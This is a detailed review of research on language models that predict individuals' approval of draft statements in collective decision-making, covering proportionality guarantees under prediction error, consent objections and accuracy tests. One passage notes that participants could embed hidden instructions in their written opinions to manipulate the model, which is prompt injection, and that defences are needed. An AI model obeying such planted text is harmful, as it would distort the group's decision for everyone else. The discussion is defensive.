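The proof starts with any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all rate some statement *α* at *θ* or higher. At the start of the first round in which the process removes one of them, the whole group is still there, so *α* has at least *n*/*k* ratings of *θ* or more. The process picks the best possible statement, which must do at least as well as *α*, so everyone it removes in that round rates their assigned statement at *θ* or higher. This includes a member of the group, so the group has no valid complaint.

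The argument needs perfect answers twice: once to find the best statement and once to identify the people who rate it highest.

With thousands of participants, the drafting model couldn't read everyone's opinions at once. Fish and colleagues prove that it can read a random sample instead, provided that opinions have some structure. Roughly, any group of people above a certain size must contain some subset for which no statement appeals to everyone in the subset and to nobody else in the group. The sample then doesn't need to grow with the population, but it does grow with the fourth power of *k*, the number of statements, so doubling *k* makes it about 16 times as large. The proxy still rates each chosen statement for all the remaining participants, so in a national process most people would influence the result mainly through predicted ratings.

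### When predictions are off by up to β

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) drops the assumption of perfect answers and limits the slate's total length instead of fixing the number of statements. With 80 participants and a 160-word limit, each participant in effect controls two words, so a group of ten can claim a 20-word statement.

They call the discriminative query *β*-accurate if every prediction, for every participant and every statement, is within *β* points of the true rating. The drafting model has three error terms. Its statement may win only a fraction *γ* of the number of supporters the best statement would win, those supporters may rate it *δ* points lower than required, and the model may search only among statements up to a fraction *μ* of the length limit.

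A version of the process then guarantees a weaker form of the standard. A group may still have a complaint, but only if the group is smaller than 1/(*γμ*) times the normal size or its ratings fall short by no more than 2*β* + *δ* points. With a perfect drafting model, the only remaining weakening is the possible shortfall of up to 2*β* points.

The doubling arises because the proxy can be wrong about two statements in opposite directions. Suppose *β* = 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and a group would rate statement P at 5 and statement Q at 3. The proxy predicts 4 for P, one point too low, and 4 for Q, one point too high. Because the predictions are equal, the process may assign Q to the whole group, leaving its members two points worse off than with P. On the agreement scale in one of Boehmer and colleagues' prompts, a 5 means agreeing with nearly everything in the statement and a 3 means agreeing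 with about half of it.

On such a scale, the guarantee weakens quickly as *β* grows. At *β* = 2, a group could get a statement it rates at 2 even though there is another it would rate at 6. At *β* = 2.5, the permitted shortfall is five points, the full width of the scale, so the guarantee rules out nothing.

A better-designed process cannot avoid this problem. Boehmer and colleagues construct a case in which a statement's supporters actually rate it at 1 + 2*β*, everyone else rates it at 1, and the proxy predicts 1 + *β* for all of them. Each prediction is within *β* of the true rating, but the predictions are identical, so they can't be used to tell who supports which statement. Any process that relies on them can fail to select the statement a group deserves.

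The process also had to change. The new one starts at the highest approval level and works down, requesting at each level a statement that enough people support. A fast version requests only statements aimed at the current level. If people truly rate a draft at 4 but the proxy predicts 3, the draft fails at level 4. At level 3, the fast version requests a new draft, which fails too if people rate it at 3 and the proxy predicts 2. This can continue until everyone has a statement at the bottom of the scale. The "Complex" version also repeats its requests for the higher levels, so the draft that people rate at 4 can come back at level 3 and pass. Only this version has the 2*β* guarantee.

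### Simulations with imperfect predictions

A worst-case bound may be a poor guide to typical results, so Boehmer and colleagues also simulated the process. They gave 60 artificial participants random positions on five issues. A statement could take a position on any of the issues, and participants rated it higher the closer its positions were to their own. Because there were so few possible statements, a computer could work out the perfect answer to every query and then add errors. The table shows how often the slates violated the exact standard.

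| Errors | Fast version | Complex version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate (*β* = 1, *δ* = 1, *γ* = *μ* = 0.85), random | 65% | 45% |
| Moderate, as harmful as the limits allow | 81% | 68% |
| Large (*β* = 2, *δ* = 2, *γ* = *μ* = 0.7), random | 98% | 100% |

An exact guarantee evidently no longer holds when errors are moderate. However, these figures don't isolate the proxy's contribution, because the drafting model's errors grew at the same time. Also, *β* = 1 means something different here than on a six-point scale, because the artificial ratings could range from −7.5 to 12.5.

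A violation can also be minor. In the moderate case the theorem would allow a shortfall of three points, and the simulated slates did much better than that. Under the Complex version, the average rating participants gave their assigned statement fell from 4.49 to 4.26. The tenth-percentile rating, which reflects how the process treats the people it serves worst, fell further, from 1.51 to 0.98.

Boehmer and colleagues then built a working system called PROSE and ran it with GPT-4o on existing texts. Three datasets contained online reviews of medicines, and the fourth held comments by 41 people from a public consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. None of these people took part in the experiment, and GPT-4o scored the results on their behalf, using a second, more elaborate prompt. By these scores, PROSE had a higher average than all four comparison methods on every dataset, although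 two of the 16 differences were either well within the range of chance or close to it. The slates still fell short of the exact standard, because between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements tested would have given some group a valid complaint against PROSE's slate.

### Can average accuracy establish a worst-case bound?

The process can run without anyone knowing *β*, but nobody can say what the theorem guarantees for a real slate until they know it. Published tests mostly report average error, which doesn't determine the largest error.

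Fish and colleagues' average error of 0.93 is, on its own, consistent with up to 46% of predictions being off by two points or more, and at *β* = 2 the guarantee is already close to empty. The average would be the same if every prediction were off by 0.93, or if about 15% were off by the full six points and the rest were perfect. That last case is far-fetched, because the proxy rarely misordered ratings that were more than one step apart.

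Reporting the largest error in a test would help only a little. Suppose researchers check 500 independent predictions and find none that is off by more than *β*. With 95% confidence, up to 0.6% of all predictions could exceed *β*. The abortion process needed roughly 2,300 predictions to build its slate, so up to about 14 of them might break the assumption. The accuracy test also covered only five statements, but *β* has to hold for every possible statement.

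So average accuracy can't establish the bound, and no finite test can establish it with certainty. But a weaker assumption may be enough for a useful guarantee. Suppose predictions stay within *β* for all but *m* participants. With a perfect drafting model, the proof can be adapted to protect groups that exceed the normal size by 2*m*. One *m* allows for prediction errors larger than *β* among the group's members, and the other allows for such errors among supporters of the drafted statement. For example, if the normal size is 20 and the errors are too large for five of 100 participants, a group would need 30 members to be sure of protection. Researchers could estimate *m* by asking a sample of participants for real ratings.

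However, this version protects people only if the proxy predicts correctly for most of their group. If 20 participants share an unusual view and the proxy is wrong about all of them for the same reason, they are not guaranteed a statement, even though there are enough of them to deserve one. A test that reports only the overall error rate would not distinguish these 20 errors from 20 unrelated ones.

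Deliberate manipulation is another problem for a worst-case assumption. Participants write the text that the model reads, so one of them could hide instructions for the model in it, an attack known as prompt injection. Fish and colleagues say the process needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions.

When the stakes are high, they also suggest checking the slate with real votes rather than relying on predictions alone ("trust, but verify"). Participants would vote on the slate alongside statements that other participants had written, and would adopt it only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint. Real votes would then support the guarantee, but only for complaints based on the statements on the ballot. Boehmer and colleagues are more cautious and say their work should at most inform decisions.

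### Models that act for people who do not take part

Participants in the abortion survey wrote at length for the process, but other researchers have studied models that would take the place of someone absent from a discussion. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a "digital representative". Unlike a proxy that returns a rating, it writes what the person would have written, and the process responds to that text.

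Jarrett and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, consider it too strict to require that a good representative be a clone of the person, with the same probability of writing any given text in any given situation. Two differently worded objections may have the same effect on the result. The requirement is also too lenient as a test, because small differences can accumulate over several rounds of discussion.

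They propose to judge representatives by outcomes instead. People and a mediator interact until they reach a final statement, and then the process is repeated with models in place of some or all of the people. The models are good representatives if the final statements are, on average, worth as much to each participant as before. The measure compares the expected value of *Q*(*ω*) in the two cases, where *ω* is now the final outcome and *Q* gives its value to each participant. It takes the largest difference over all the mediators and value functions under consideration.

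The researchers fine-tuned language models on data from the Habermas Machine to reproduce what individual participants wrote, and concluded that training digital representatives is feasible. An earlier version appeared at a workshop in 2023, before much more capable models existed. The uses they describe are modest, mainly simulating discussions so that designers can improve a procedure before real people use it.

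Judging by outcomes makes sense for that purpose but is a weak test of whether a model may act for somebody. Under majority rule, a representative for someone on the losing side of a 90 to 10 vote could vote at random without changing the outcome. The more often someone loses, or the larger the group, the easier it is for a bad representative to pass. A test for real use would also have to compare the model's answers with those the person would have given, especially when the person is in the minority. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), a later paper, analyzes such representatives using game theory, the study of how people act when the result also depends on what others do.

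Augmented democracy extends the idea from a single discussion to public policy in general. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo found that predictions improved an estimate of what a whole population preferred. That is useful for a survey, but in a decision a small error can change the outcome. If 52% of people oppose a proposal and the models overestimate support by three points, the proposal passes. The experiment also has no equivalent of balanced justified representation, so even a perfect estimate of the totals would not settle what a large minority is entitled to.

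## The view that a prediction should not count as a person's approval

Some researchers who think models predict votes well still oppose counting the predictions as votes. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) examines how language models could help Polis, an online platform where people post short comments on a public question and vote on each other's. The researchers, who work at the non-profit that maintains Polis and at Anthropic, an AI company, ran a pilot test of vote prediction. It went well, which they saw as both an opportunity and a serious risk. They want such predictions "only to amplify participants' voices, never to replace them".

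They reject replacement on both "ethical and performance grounds". These grounds need different replies because a performance objection weakens as models improve, while an ethical objection might apply equally to a proxy that is never wrong. One way to separate them is to ask which objections would remain if the proxy were perfect.

### Objections that a perfect proxy would answer

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, make the same distinction. They reviewed 16 proposals, including three commercial products, for replacing human participants with models in research and AI development. Fourteen cited speed as a reason, eight cited cost, and only one was critical of the idea overall.

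Agnew and colleagues list four practical obstacles. Models make things up, represent minority opinions poorly, and can't reproduce non-verbal measures such as reaction times. They also learn attitudes from text that goes out of date. A model trained on data from before 2018, for example, would have missed the change in social media users' privacy concerns after the Cambridge Analytica scandal that March. Agnew and colleagues accept that technical progress may remove all four. Two of them already matter less for proxies, since approving a text doesn't involve reaction times and a participant's recent written opinion can show that their views have changed.

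Small and colleagues' performance objection is that predictions may systematically misrepresent people whose views don't fit a familiar ideological type. This is a serious worry, but it is about accuracy. Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies* says that people contribute nuances that models cannot, "no matter how good the technology is". That claim is also about accuracy, because it is a forecast of how good models can get, even though it sounds like an objection in principle.

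Most of this criticism is about research rather than voting. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology can't do without human subjects. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists treating a model's output as human evidence as one of its six fallacies. This point also applies to voting, because a proxy's accuracy can only be checked against real answers, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has to keep asking some of the participants.

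### Approval as an act

The strongest argument against counting predictions as votes is that approval is something a person does. A member who votes for a statement allows the group to speak in their name and accepts some responsibility for the text. If their vote is only predicted, they have done neither, even if the prediction is correct. Similarly, a patient has not consented to an operation if the surgeon could have asked and didn't, however certain the surgeon was that the patient would agree.

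*Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on the ethics of AI models of individual minds, applies this concern to both medicine and politics. In its medical example, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient and then treats the patient himself. The paper warns that simulation can replace consultation and consent, and that decision-makers may treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as the real community's. It also warns that institutions may prefer simulation because real participation would be slower, more expensive or more resistant. If so, organisers will be most tempted to skip the vote when they expect opposition.

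Agnew and colleagues are mainly concerned with power. They draw on Sherry Arnstein, who argued in a 1969 essay on citizen participation that real participation redistributes power to people who lack it. Participants can withhold information, opt out, complain or resist. They lose these options when a model replaces them, and the developers gain control.

A refusal can give a member bargaining power as well as convey information, so even a proxy that predicted refusals perfectly would not replace a real vote. Suppose a member agrees with a statement but won't approve it until the group changes something else. In a real vote, the others have to negotiate with her or go ahead without her support. An organiser who has only predicted her refusal can quietly choose a different draft without giving her a chance to bargain.

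The simplest of the three main replies to the authorisation argument is to treat the prediction as advice. If people vote on the final statement, nobody has to claim that a prediction authorised it. This fully answers the argument, although predictions still affect which drafts people see.

Another reply is that people can authorise a procedure without approving each result, as when a club lets a committee settle the wording of a letter. Agnew and colleagues accept that participants may want to give up their role, but insist that someone has to ask them. *AI Automatons* (2025), a paper on AI systems intended to imitate humans, helps specify what to ask. It distinguishes control over whether someone is simulated, over which of their characteristics are simulated, and over how the simulation is developed. Answering a survey doesn't mean agreeing to any of these.

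If members knowingly delegate a decision to a process that uses predictions, the result may bind them. Organisers could then truthfully say that the members agreed to the process, but not that they approved the statement.

The third reply is that elected representatives also guess what people want. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* points out that a vote for a party is only an indirect signal of what a citizen thinks about individual policies. Models can capture individual preferences that party lines don't reflect, so if the only objection to using models as proxies were that they guess, they might be an improvement on parliaments.

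But representatives vote in their own names, and their constituents can question them and vote them out. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, objects that simulated people usually have no way to "see, sanction, or correct" the systems that simulate them. So the comparison with parliaments supports a proxy that the participant has appointed and can dismiss, but gives much less support to one an organiser has built from survey answers.

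The authorisation argument therefore shows that predicted approval should not be described as approval, however accurate the prediction. It doesn't rule out using predictions to make decisions if participants have knowingly agreed to this and can withdraw.

### Whether people who lose accept the result

A group also needs the people on the losing side of a decision to go along with it. Political scientists call it "losers' consent" when these people accept the outcome as legitimate, and many think this depends more on whether the process seemed fair than on the outcome. If so, the losing side could stop cooperating if predictions replaced votes. Small and colleagues feared a "crisis of faith" in deliberation if simulations replaced whole groups of people.

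*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent that included predictions of this kind. In it, 181 online workers in the US voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and strong priority for domestic applicants over foreign ones. A week earlier, about half of them had done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used each transcript to predict how far that person would agree with each proposal, from 0 to 100.

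None of these predictions counted as votes. The software used them to place interviewees on a map of opinion and to pick three people for others to learn about, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. About half the participants, some interviewed and some not, saw the map and could listen to recordings of the people on it.

The researchers checked the predictions against the positions that interviewees stated themselves. The model predicted the correct side (for or against) 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.72. The average error was 17 points after they fitted one scale to the other. This fitting would hide any tendency to overestimate everyone by the same amount.

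Fulay and colleagues wanted to study people on the losing side of a decision, so they showed every participant an outcome that went against the participant's position, regardless of the votes or predictions. For participants who saw the map, the researchers also chose which interviewees appeared on it, so that the average predicted support matched the staged result.

The table shows how seeing the map affected people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations.

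| Outcome | Effect of the map | 90% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision was reached | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 | < 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 | < 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 | 0.06 |

The evidence for understanding and trust is strong for an experiment of this size. It is weaker for willingness to abide by the decision, which is the closest of the four to losers' consent.

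The map raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had been interviewed, 0.53 less than among those who hadn't. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. Being interviewed made people feel more heard (by 0.51 among those who didn't see the map) but had no significant effect on their trust.

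This counts against the participation argument but doesn't refute it. All the participants cast a real vote, so the experiment can't show how people would react if a prediction replaced their vote. A direct test would give two groups the same unwelcome result, telling one that it came from their votes and the other that it came from predictions of their votes. Until someone runs such a test, the argument is plausible but unproven for cases where predictions replace votes.

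The experiment also shows why acceptance alone is a poor test of legitimacy. In follow-up interviews, some participants said they had wondered whether the percentages were real. One was reassured by hearing their own recording, which convinced them that the profiles came from real participants. But the researchers had fixed the result in advance. A well-designed display can evidently increase trust in a decision that wasn't based on anyone's votes, so an organiser can't justify using proxies just by showing that participants accept the outcome.

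### Views that form while people read and argue

People often form or change their views while reading a draft and arguing about it, but the discussion so far assumes that they already have a view to predict. Small and colleagues argue that taking away the chance to deliberate with others "fails to respect human agency in building shared understanding".

If views change during discussion, a proxy could correctly predict participants' first reactions to a draft but not whether they would approve it afterwards. Suppose it correctly predicts that 55 of 100 participants would approve a draft on first reading. During an hour of discussion, 15 supporters turn against the draft after learning that the plan would close a clinic they use, and five opponents decide to support it. Now only 45 approve, so a decision based on the original prediction would adopt a statement that most of the group rejects.

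A better model might predict the discussion as well. Jarrett and colleagues' digital representatives, which write what a person would have written, are a step towards this. But predicting a discussion is much harder, because what one participant says depends on what the others have said. The same group might also reach different conclusions depending on who spoke first. In that case even a perfect model could give only the probability of each conclusion, and the group would still have to hold the discussion to find out which one it reached.

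The evidence on how much views change is mixed. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found that groups were less divided after deliberating with the Habermas Machine than before. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the map were somewhat more likely to report that their stance had shifted, but their measured support for the policies changed by only 0.10 standard deviations on average (*p* = 0.32). Individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in this average. The proposals were also on familiar, polarising subjects, and views on the exact wording of a new statement may be less settled. Participants also couldn't talk to each other.

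Deliberation has other benefits that no prediction can provide. Small and colleagues mention mutual understanding, civic empowerment and the emergence of leaders. Even if a simulated discussion reached the right result, the people it simulated would be no better informed about each other.

A bare vote doesn't provide these benefits either. Someone who spends a minute reading a statement and clicks "agree" hasn't deliberated with anybody. So the argument supports discussion rather than voting, and proxies could help if they saved time that the group then spent talking. It is a strong objection only to systems that remove the discussion as well as the vote.

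### Predictions that nobody can contest

People can't object to a prediction they never see. *AI Automatons* raises a related concern about "consent circumvention", where an operator decides whom to simulate without asking them. More accurate models would make fewer mistakes to correct, but even someone whose views the model predicted perfectly would still have reason to want to know what view the system had recorded for them, and to be able to change their mind.

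Good design can mostly address this objection. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants voted before they saw the map, so the predictions couldn't influence their votes. Interviewed participants saw their own predicted position and the parts of their interview that others would see, and they could correct the position using a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" The experiment didn't test this control separately, so nobody knows how much it contributed to trust.

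Small and colleagues suggest showing Polis participants a kind of progress bar for how well the system represents their position. This would help people decide how long to keep voting, though they warn that an overconfident system could encourage people to leave too early.

If there are too many drafts for a participant to check every prediction, they could instead check the model's short summary of their position, since one mistake about that position may cause many wrong predictions. Some of Fulay and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI would distort what they had said, and one wanted to be able to compare its summaries with the transcript. Organisers could offer these checks with current models.

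### People who say nothing

Defenders of prediction can point out that real votes also leave out many people's views. When Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in 2018, about 2,000 of its 65,000 residents, or about 3%, took part. Small and colleagues call this remarkably high, because 0.1% to 0.3% would be typical of a deliberative exercise in a town that size. Participants' own votes are also incomplete, since a large Polis conversation can contain thousands of comments and most participants vote on fewer than 100.

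Refusing to use predictions also has drawbacks. Some opinion groups vote more than others, so a simple count of real votes gives extra weight to people with more time or stronger feelings. *Habermolt* likewise observes that when AI-mediated deliberation keeps people involved, limited attention restricts how much they can participate.

Small and colleagues accept part of this reply. They would consider inferring the missing votes of people who have taken part, which is what they mean by amplifying voices. They would do so with safeguards such as publishing real and inferred totals side by side, adding margins of error, or using only high-confidence predictions.

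In practice, amplifying a person's input is hard to distinguish from replacing it. If someone votes on three comments out of 1,000 and a model fills in the other 997, their real votes hardly affect the result. Separate totals for real and predicted votes at least show how much of a statement's apparent support comes from predictions.

The reply is much weaker for people who never took part. The system may know little about them beyond their age and where they live, so its predictions are likely to be least reliable for the people it is supposed to include. Some may also have stayed away on purpose. If residents boycott a consultation because they think it is a sham, using a prediction to count them as approving its final statement overrides the one view they chose to express.

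## How accurately models predict one person's approval

Views on what predictions may replace differ first on how accurate the predictions must be. Mediocre predictions can still produce a useful shortlist, but predictions that replace votes have to be accurate about individuals.

Some tests measure how well a model predicts whether a person will approve a written statement. Others measure how well it predicts something similar, such as which of two chatbot replies a person prefers or how they answer a survey. Few tests of statement approval report both a good simple baseline and the participants' self-consistency, which are needed to interpret the results.

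### Reward models trained on agreement ratings

Bakker and colleagues tested their reward model on questions not in its training data, using every pair of statements that a participant had rated differently.

They compared it with six baselines. One always picked the longer statement, and the other five picked the statement whose wording was closer to the participant's opinion. Three of those five measured closeness with ROUGE scores, which were based on shared words, shared two-word phrases and the longest shared sequence of words, respectively. The fourth used BLEU, which combines matches between phrases of several lengths, and the fifth used tf-idf, which gives more weight to rare words.

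The reward model beat all six. A second round of data collection improved its accuracy by about 1%, and Bakker and colleagues stopped there, partly because the gain was so small. They trained each version only once, so the gain could be due to chance.

These baselines are easy to beat. Word overlap is a poor guide to agreement, because supporters and opponents of a smoking ban use many of the same words. More importantly, none of the baselines can identify a statement that almost everybody likes. A model could quite possibly beat all six by detecting clear, moderate writing, without using the participant's opinion. One test would be to give the reward model a different participant's opinion and measure how far its accuracy fell. If it hardly fell, the model would not be predicting individual approval.

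The test conditions also favoured the model. Participants rated each statement with their own written opinion displayed above it, so they saw the same text the model used. Someone voting a week later might think of considerations they never wrote down.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, took the same approach with the Habermas Machine, where the written opinions averaged 65 words. They tried two ways of getting predictions from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is larger than their reward model. They asked it to rank the statements as a given participant would, and they also calculated the probability it assigned to each statement's wording, given the participant's opinion. Both methods beat chance but did significantly worse than the reward model.

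Training on real rankings improved predictions more than using a much larger model did, at least in 2024 and with profiles of only 65 words. A prompted model might do better with more information about each person.

### Leaving out inconsistent raters

Bakker and colleagues' participants gave their second rating of each statement in the same session as the first, in a new random order. The researchers measured each person's self-consistency with a linearly weighted kappa, which compares the average gap between the two ratings with the gap one would expect if the ratings were paired up at random:

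*κ* = 1 − (observed gap / gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical ratings both times, and 0 means no more consistency than chance. In early batches of data, participants' kappas fell into two clusters, separated at about 0.6. Bakker and colleagues thought the people in the lower cluster weren't paying attention, and excluded everyone below 0.6. This left 1,028 of 1,524 participants (67%) in the training data and 1,164 of 1,687 (69%) in the evaluation data.

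The exclusion makes sense for training, since a model can't learn anything from random clicks. But kappa also depends on how much a person's ratings vary, as an example with two invented participants shows.

| Participant | Average gap between first and second rating | Gap expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves some statements and hates others | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
| Is lukewarm about all of them | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

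The lukewarm participant's ratings moved half as far as the other participant's, yet the threshold excludes only the lukewarm one. Some of the excluded third of participants may therefore have been attentive people who saw little difference between the drafts.

Accuracy measured only on consistent raters overstates how well a proxy would match the votes of a real group, which can't exclude a third of its members. Suppose a proxy orders 75% of pairs correctly for the consistent 69% of participants and 55% for the rest. Its accuracy for the whole group is then about 69%. The lower accuracy may not be the proxy's fault, because a person who answers at random has no stable approval to predict.

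### A detailed survey on one topic

The best published figures for approval of statements come from Fish and colleagues. In their abortion survey, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale and ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly. The average prediction also rose roughly in line with the true rating.

Whether an average error of 0.93 is small depends on how spread out the ratings were. If all seven ratings were equally common, always guessing the middle one would give an average error of 1.71, and 0.93 would be a large improvement. If 40% of ratings were in the middle, 20% one step away on each side and 10% two steps away on each side, the same guess would be off by only 0.80 on average, and the model would be less accurate than the guess. Fish and colleagues compared the model only with a predictor that always gives the same answer, and only on the ordering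 of pairs.

Accuracy was 83.3% for pairs about the same statement and 87.4% for pairs from the same person. These figures are more informative because neither the popularity of some statements nor the generosity of some raters could explain both on its own.

Fish and colleagues conclude that the model captures how a particular person responds to a particular statement. They are probably right, but the two figures don't quite prove it. A predictor that only added a person's usual generosity to a statement's usual popularity could still rank people on the same statement by generosity and rank statements for the same person by popularity. It would use no information about how a particular person and statement fit together.

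Such a predictor fails when people disagree about which statement is better.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 5 |

An additive predictor has to put A and B in the same order for both participants, so it is right about only one of them. Accuracy on crossed cases like this one would show directly whether a proxy predicts individuals. The five abortion statements each took a distinct position, so crossed cases were presumably common, and an additive predictor would have been unlikely to reach 83% or 87%. An additive predictor could do very well on a topic where most people agree about which drafts are better.

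A stronger baseline, which nobody has reported for these data, would use only ratings, predicting each participant's rating of a statement from those of participants who rated the other statements similarly. The model's input included the participant's ratings of the other four statements, and someone who gives a strongly pro-choice statement a 6 and a strongly pro-life one a 0 is unlikely to give another pro-life statement a 5. The baseline can't predict ratings of a new draft that nobody has rated, which is the main reason for using a language model. But it would show how much of the 86.7% came from the free-text answers and how much from the other ratings.

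### Votes on Polis comments

Boehmer and colleagues tested proxies on votes from a real public consultation, the Polis conversation in Bowling Green. Of its 2,031 users, 51 had voted for at least five comments by other people and against at least five. For each of these 51 users, the researchers randomly picked five comments of each kind, and GPT-4o scored all ten based on what that user had written.

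For 84% of users (interval 72.5% to 92.1%), the average score was higher for the comments they upvoted than for the ones they downvoted. Guessing would give 50%. Each comparison is within one user, so users who upvote generously don't inflate the result, but popular comments might. If most people upvoted the same comments, a model could do well by scoring sensible suggestions highly, without any information about the user. Boehmer and colleagues didn't report a baseline for this.

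The 84% also comes from averaging five scores on each side, which cancels much of the error, so it isn't the accuracy of a single prediction. Boehmer and colleagues don't give a figure for single pairs, but we can make a rough estimate if we assume that the scores of upvoted and downvoted comments follow bell curves with the same spread, *σ*, and that the distance between the two curves is the same for every user.

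1. The gap between two averages of five scores has a standard deviation of *σ*√(2/5). The gap between two single scores has a standard deviation of *σ*√2, which is √5, or about 2.24, times as large.
2. For averages to come out in the right order 84% of the time, the distance between the curves must be 0.99 standard deviations of the gap between averages.
3. The same distance is 0.99 / 2.24 = 0.44 standard deviations of the gap between single scores.
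4. A bell curve has 67% of its area on the right side of that point.

So the proxy would order about 67% of single pairs correctly, and converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range of 61% to 74%. This assumes that the proxy works equally well for everybody. If it instead separated the two kinds of comment perfectly for 68% of users and did no better than chance for the other 32%, it would score 84% on both averages and single pairs. Per-user results would show which case is closer to the truth.

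Boehmer and colleagues ran the test with two designs of the discriminative query. In the first, the model scores how much the user would agree with a statement, and the software subtracts up to one point if the statement leaves out details the user mentioned. They added this penalty because language models tended to favour short, generic statements. In the second, the model summarises the user's opinion, lists what the statement omits and contradicts, and then gives a score. Both designs were right for 84% of users.

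The two designs agreed less than this suggests. For each user, the researchers took the difference between the average scores of upvoted and downvoted comments. Across the 51 users, these differences had a correlation of only 0.13 between the two designs. The researchers present this as an advantage because they built slates with one design and evaluated them with the other, and an evaluation is more informative if it doesn't repeat the errors of the process it checks.

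Both designs used the same underlying model to score the same ten comments for each user, so their scores would have moved together if each had measured the user's approval precisely. The low correlation therefore suggests that how strongly a user seems to prefer one comment to another depends a good deal on how the prompt is worded. With 51 users, the correlation is uncertain, and the data are consistent with values from about −0.15 to 0.39.

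The two designs tended to fail on the same people. Both were right for 39 users, only one was right for eight, and both were wrong for four. If their failures had been independent, one would expect both to be wrong for only about one user. The sample is small, but some users seem hard to predict however the question is phrased, so combining several prompts would probably not fix every error.

Fish and colleagues describe an earlier pilot on Polis votes, by Small and colleagues, as closely related to their own test. The pilot dates from 2023, so it is at most weak evidence about what current models can do.

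### Preferences between chatbot replies

Much of the recent work on predicting individual preferences aims to make chatbots suit each user. A personalised reward model serves nearly the same purpose as Bakker and colleagues' model, but it compares replies to a user's request instead of statements for a group.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features (2025)* gives a simple mathematical form for such models. Training produces a set of general features of a reply, *φ*<sub>1</sub> to *φ<sub>m</sub>*, which all users share. Each user *i* has their own weights, and the predicted score of a reply *x* is

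*r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = *w*<sub>*i*1</sub>*φ*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *w<sub>im</sub>φ<sub>m</sub>*(*x*)

For a new user, the model only has to learn the weights, which takes far fewer answers than learning a whole reward model. In experiments, the method either clearly beat the alternatives, including a reward model that treated all users alike, or matched them with a simpler design, depending on how much the people in the training data disagreed.

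The same should hold for group statements. When most people prefer the same draft, predicting the majority's choice for everyone is already accurate, so personalisation can add little. Disagreement lowers the accuracy that a model can reach by giving everyone the same answer. On some widely used datasets of human comparisons, disagreement between raters limits such a model to 60% to 70% accuracy. A model given information about who is answering can in principle exceed that limit.

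Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, write that earlier personalised reward models reduce a person's preferences to a small, fixed set of principles and generalise poorly to new users who have given little feedback. Poor generalisation would matter a great deal for a group statement, since most participants would be new to the system and have answered only a few questions.

Researchers at Alibaba built a model that groups users with similar preferences, so it can use what it has learned about other users when predicting one user's choices. They tested it on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two anonymous replies, and PRISM, a dataset that links people's survey answers to their ratings of live conversations with language models. With 8 billion parameters, the model beat baselines with around 70 billion. Using more computation for each user's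 predictions improved accuracy by roughly another 3%.

A person may choose a reply because it is shorter, friendlier or better formatted, and the choice alone doesn't show whether content or presentation decided it. Personalized RewardBench, a newer benchmark, is designed to remove differences in general quality. Both replies in each pair are correct, relevant and helpful, and human evaluators confirmed that what separates them is personal preference, according to a summary on the website OpenTrain. The best models choose correctly about 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

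No comparable test exists for group statements, though such a test would answer the main doubt about Bakker and colleagues' result. Evaluators could select pairs of drafts that are equally well written and differ only in the compromise they propose, so that a proxy couldn't do well by relying on style.

Accuracy on such tests may also be a poor measure of how useful a model is. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that the accuracy of personalised reward models did not predict how well they steered a language model's writing towards a user's preferences. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than using the reward models. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, it beat the best reward-based method by three to five points on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words.

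This finding applies only partly to proxies. A proxy that ranks finished drafts does much the same thing in use as in a test, whereas steering a text as a model writes it requires judging unfinished sentences. Designers should still check whether groups end up with statements they like better, as Bakker and colleagues did, not only whether the proxy scores well in tests.

### Interviews and digital twins

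Researchers have also built models of individual people from long interviews or questionnaires and tested them on questions about many subjects. These models predict survey answers and behaviour in experiments, not approval of a draft. The studies are still useful here because they have large samples, and some measured self-consistency and varied the profile.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 US residents for about two hours each and gave a language model each person's transcript. The model then answered as that person when given questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its answers matched 69% of the person's answers. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their earlier answers.

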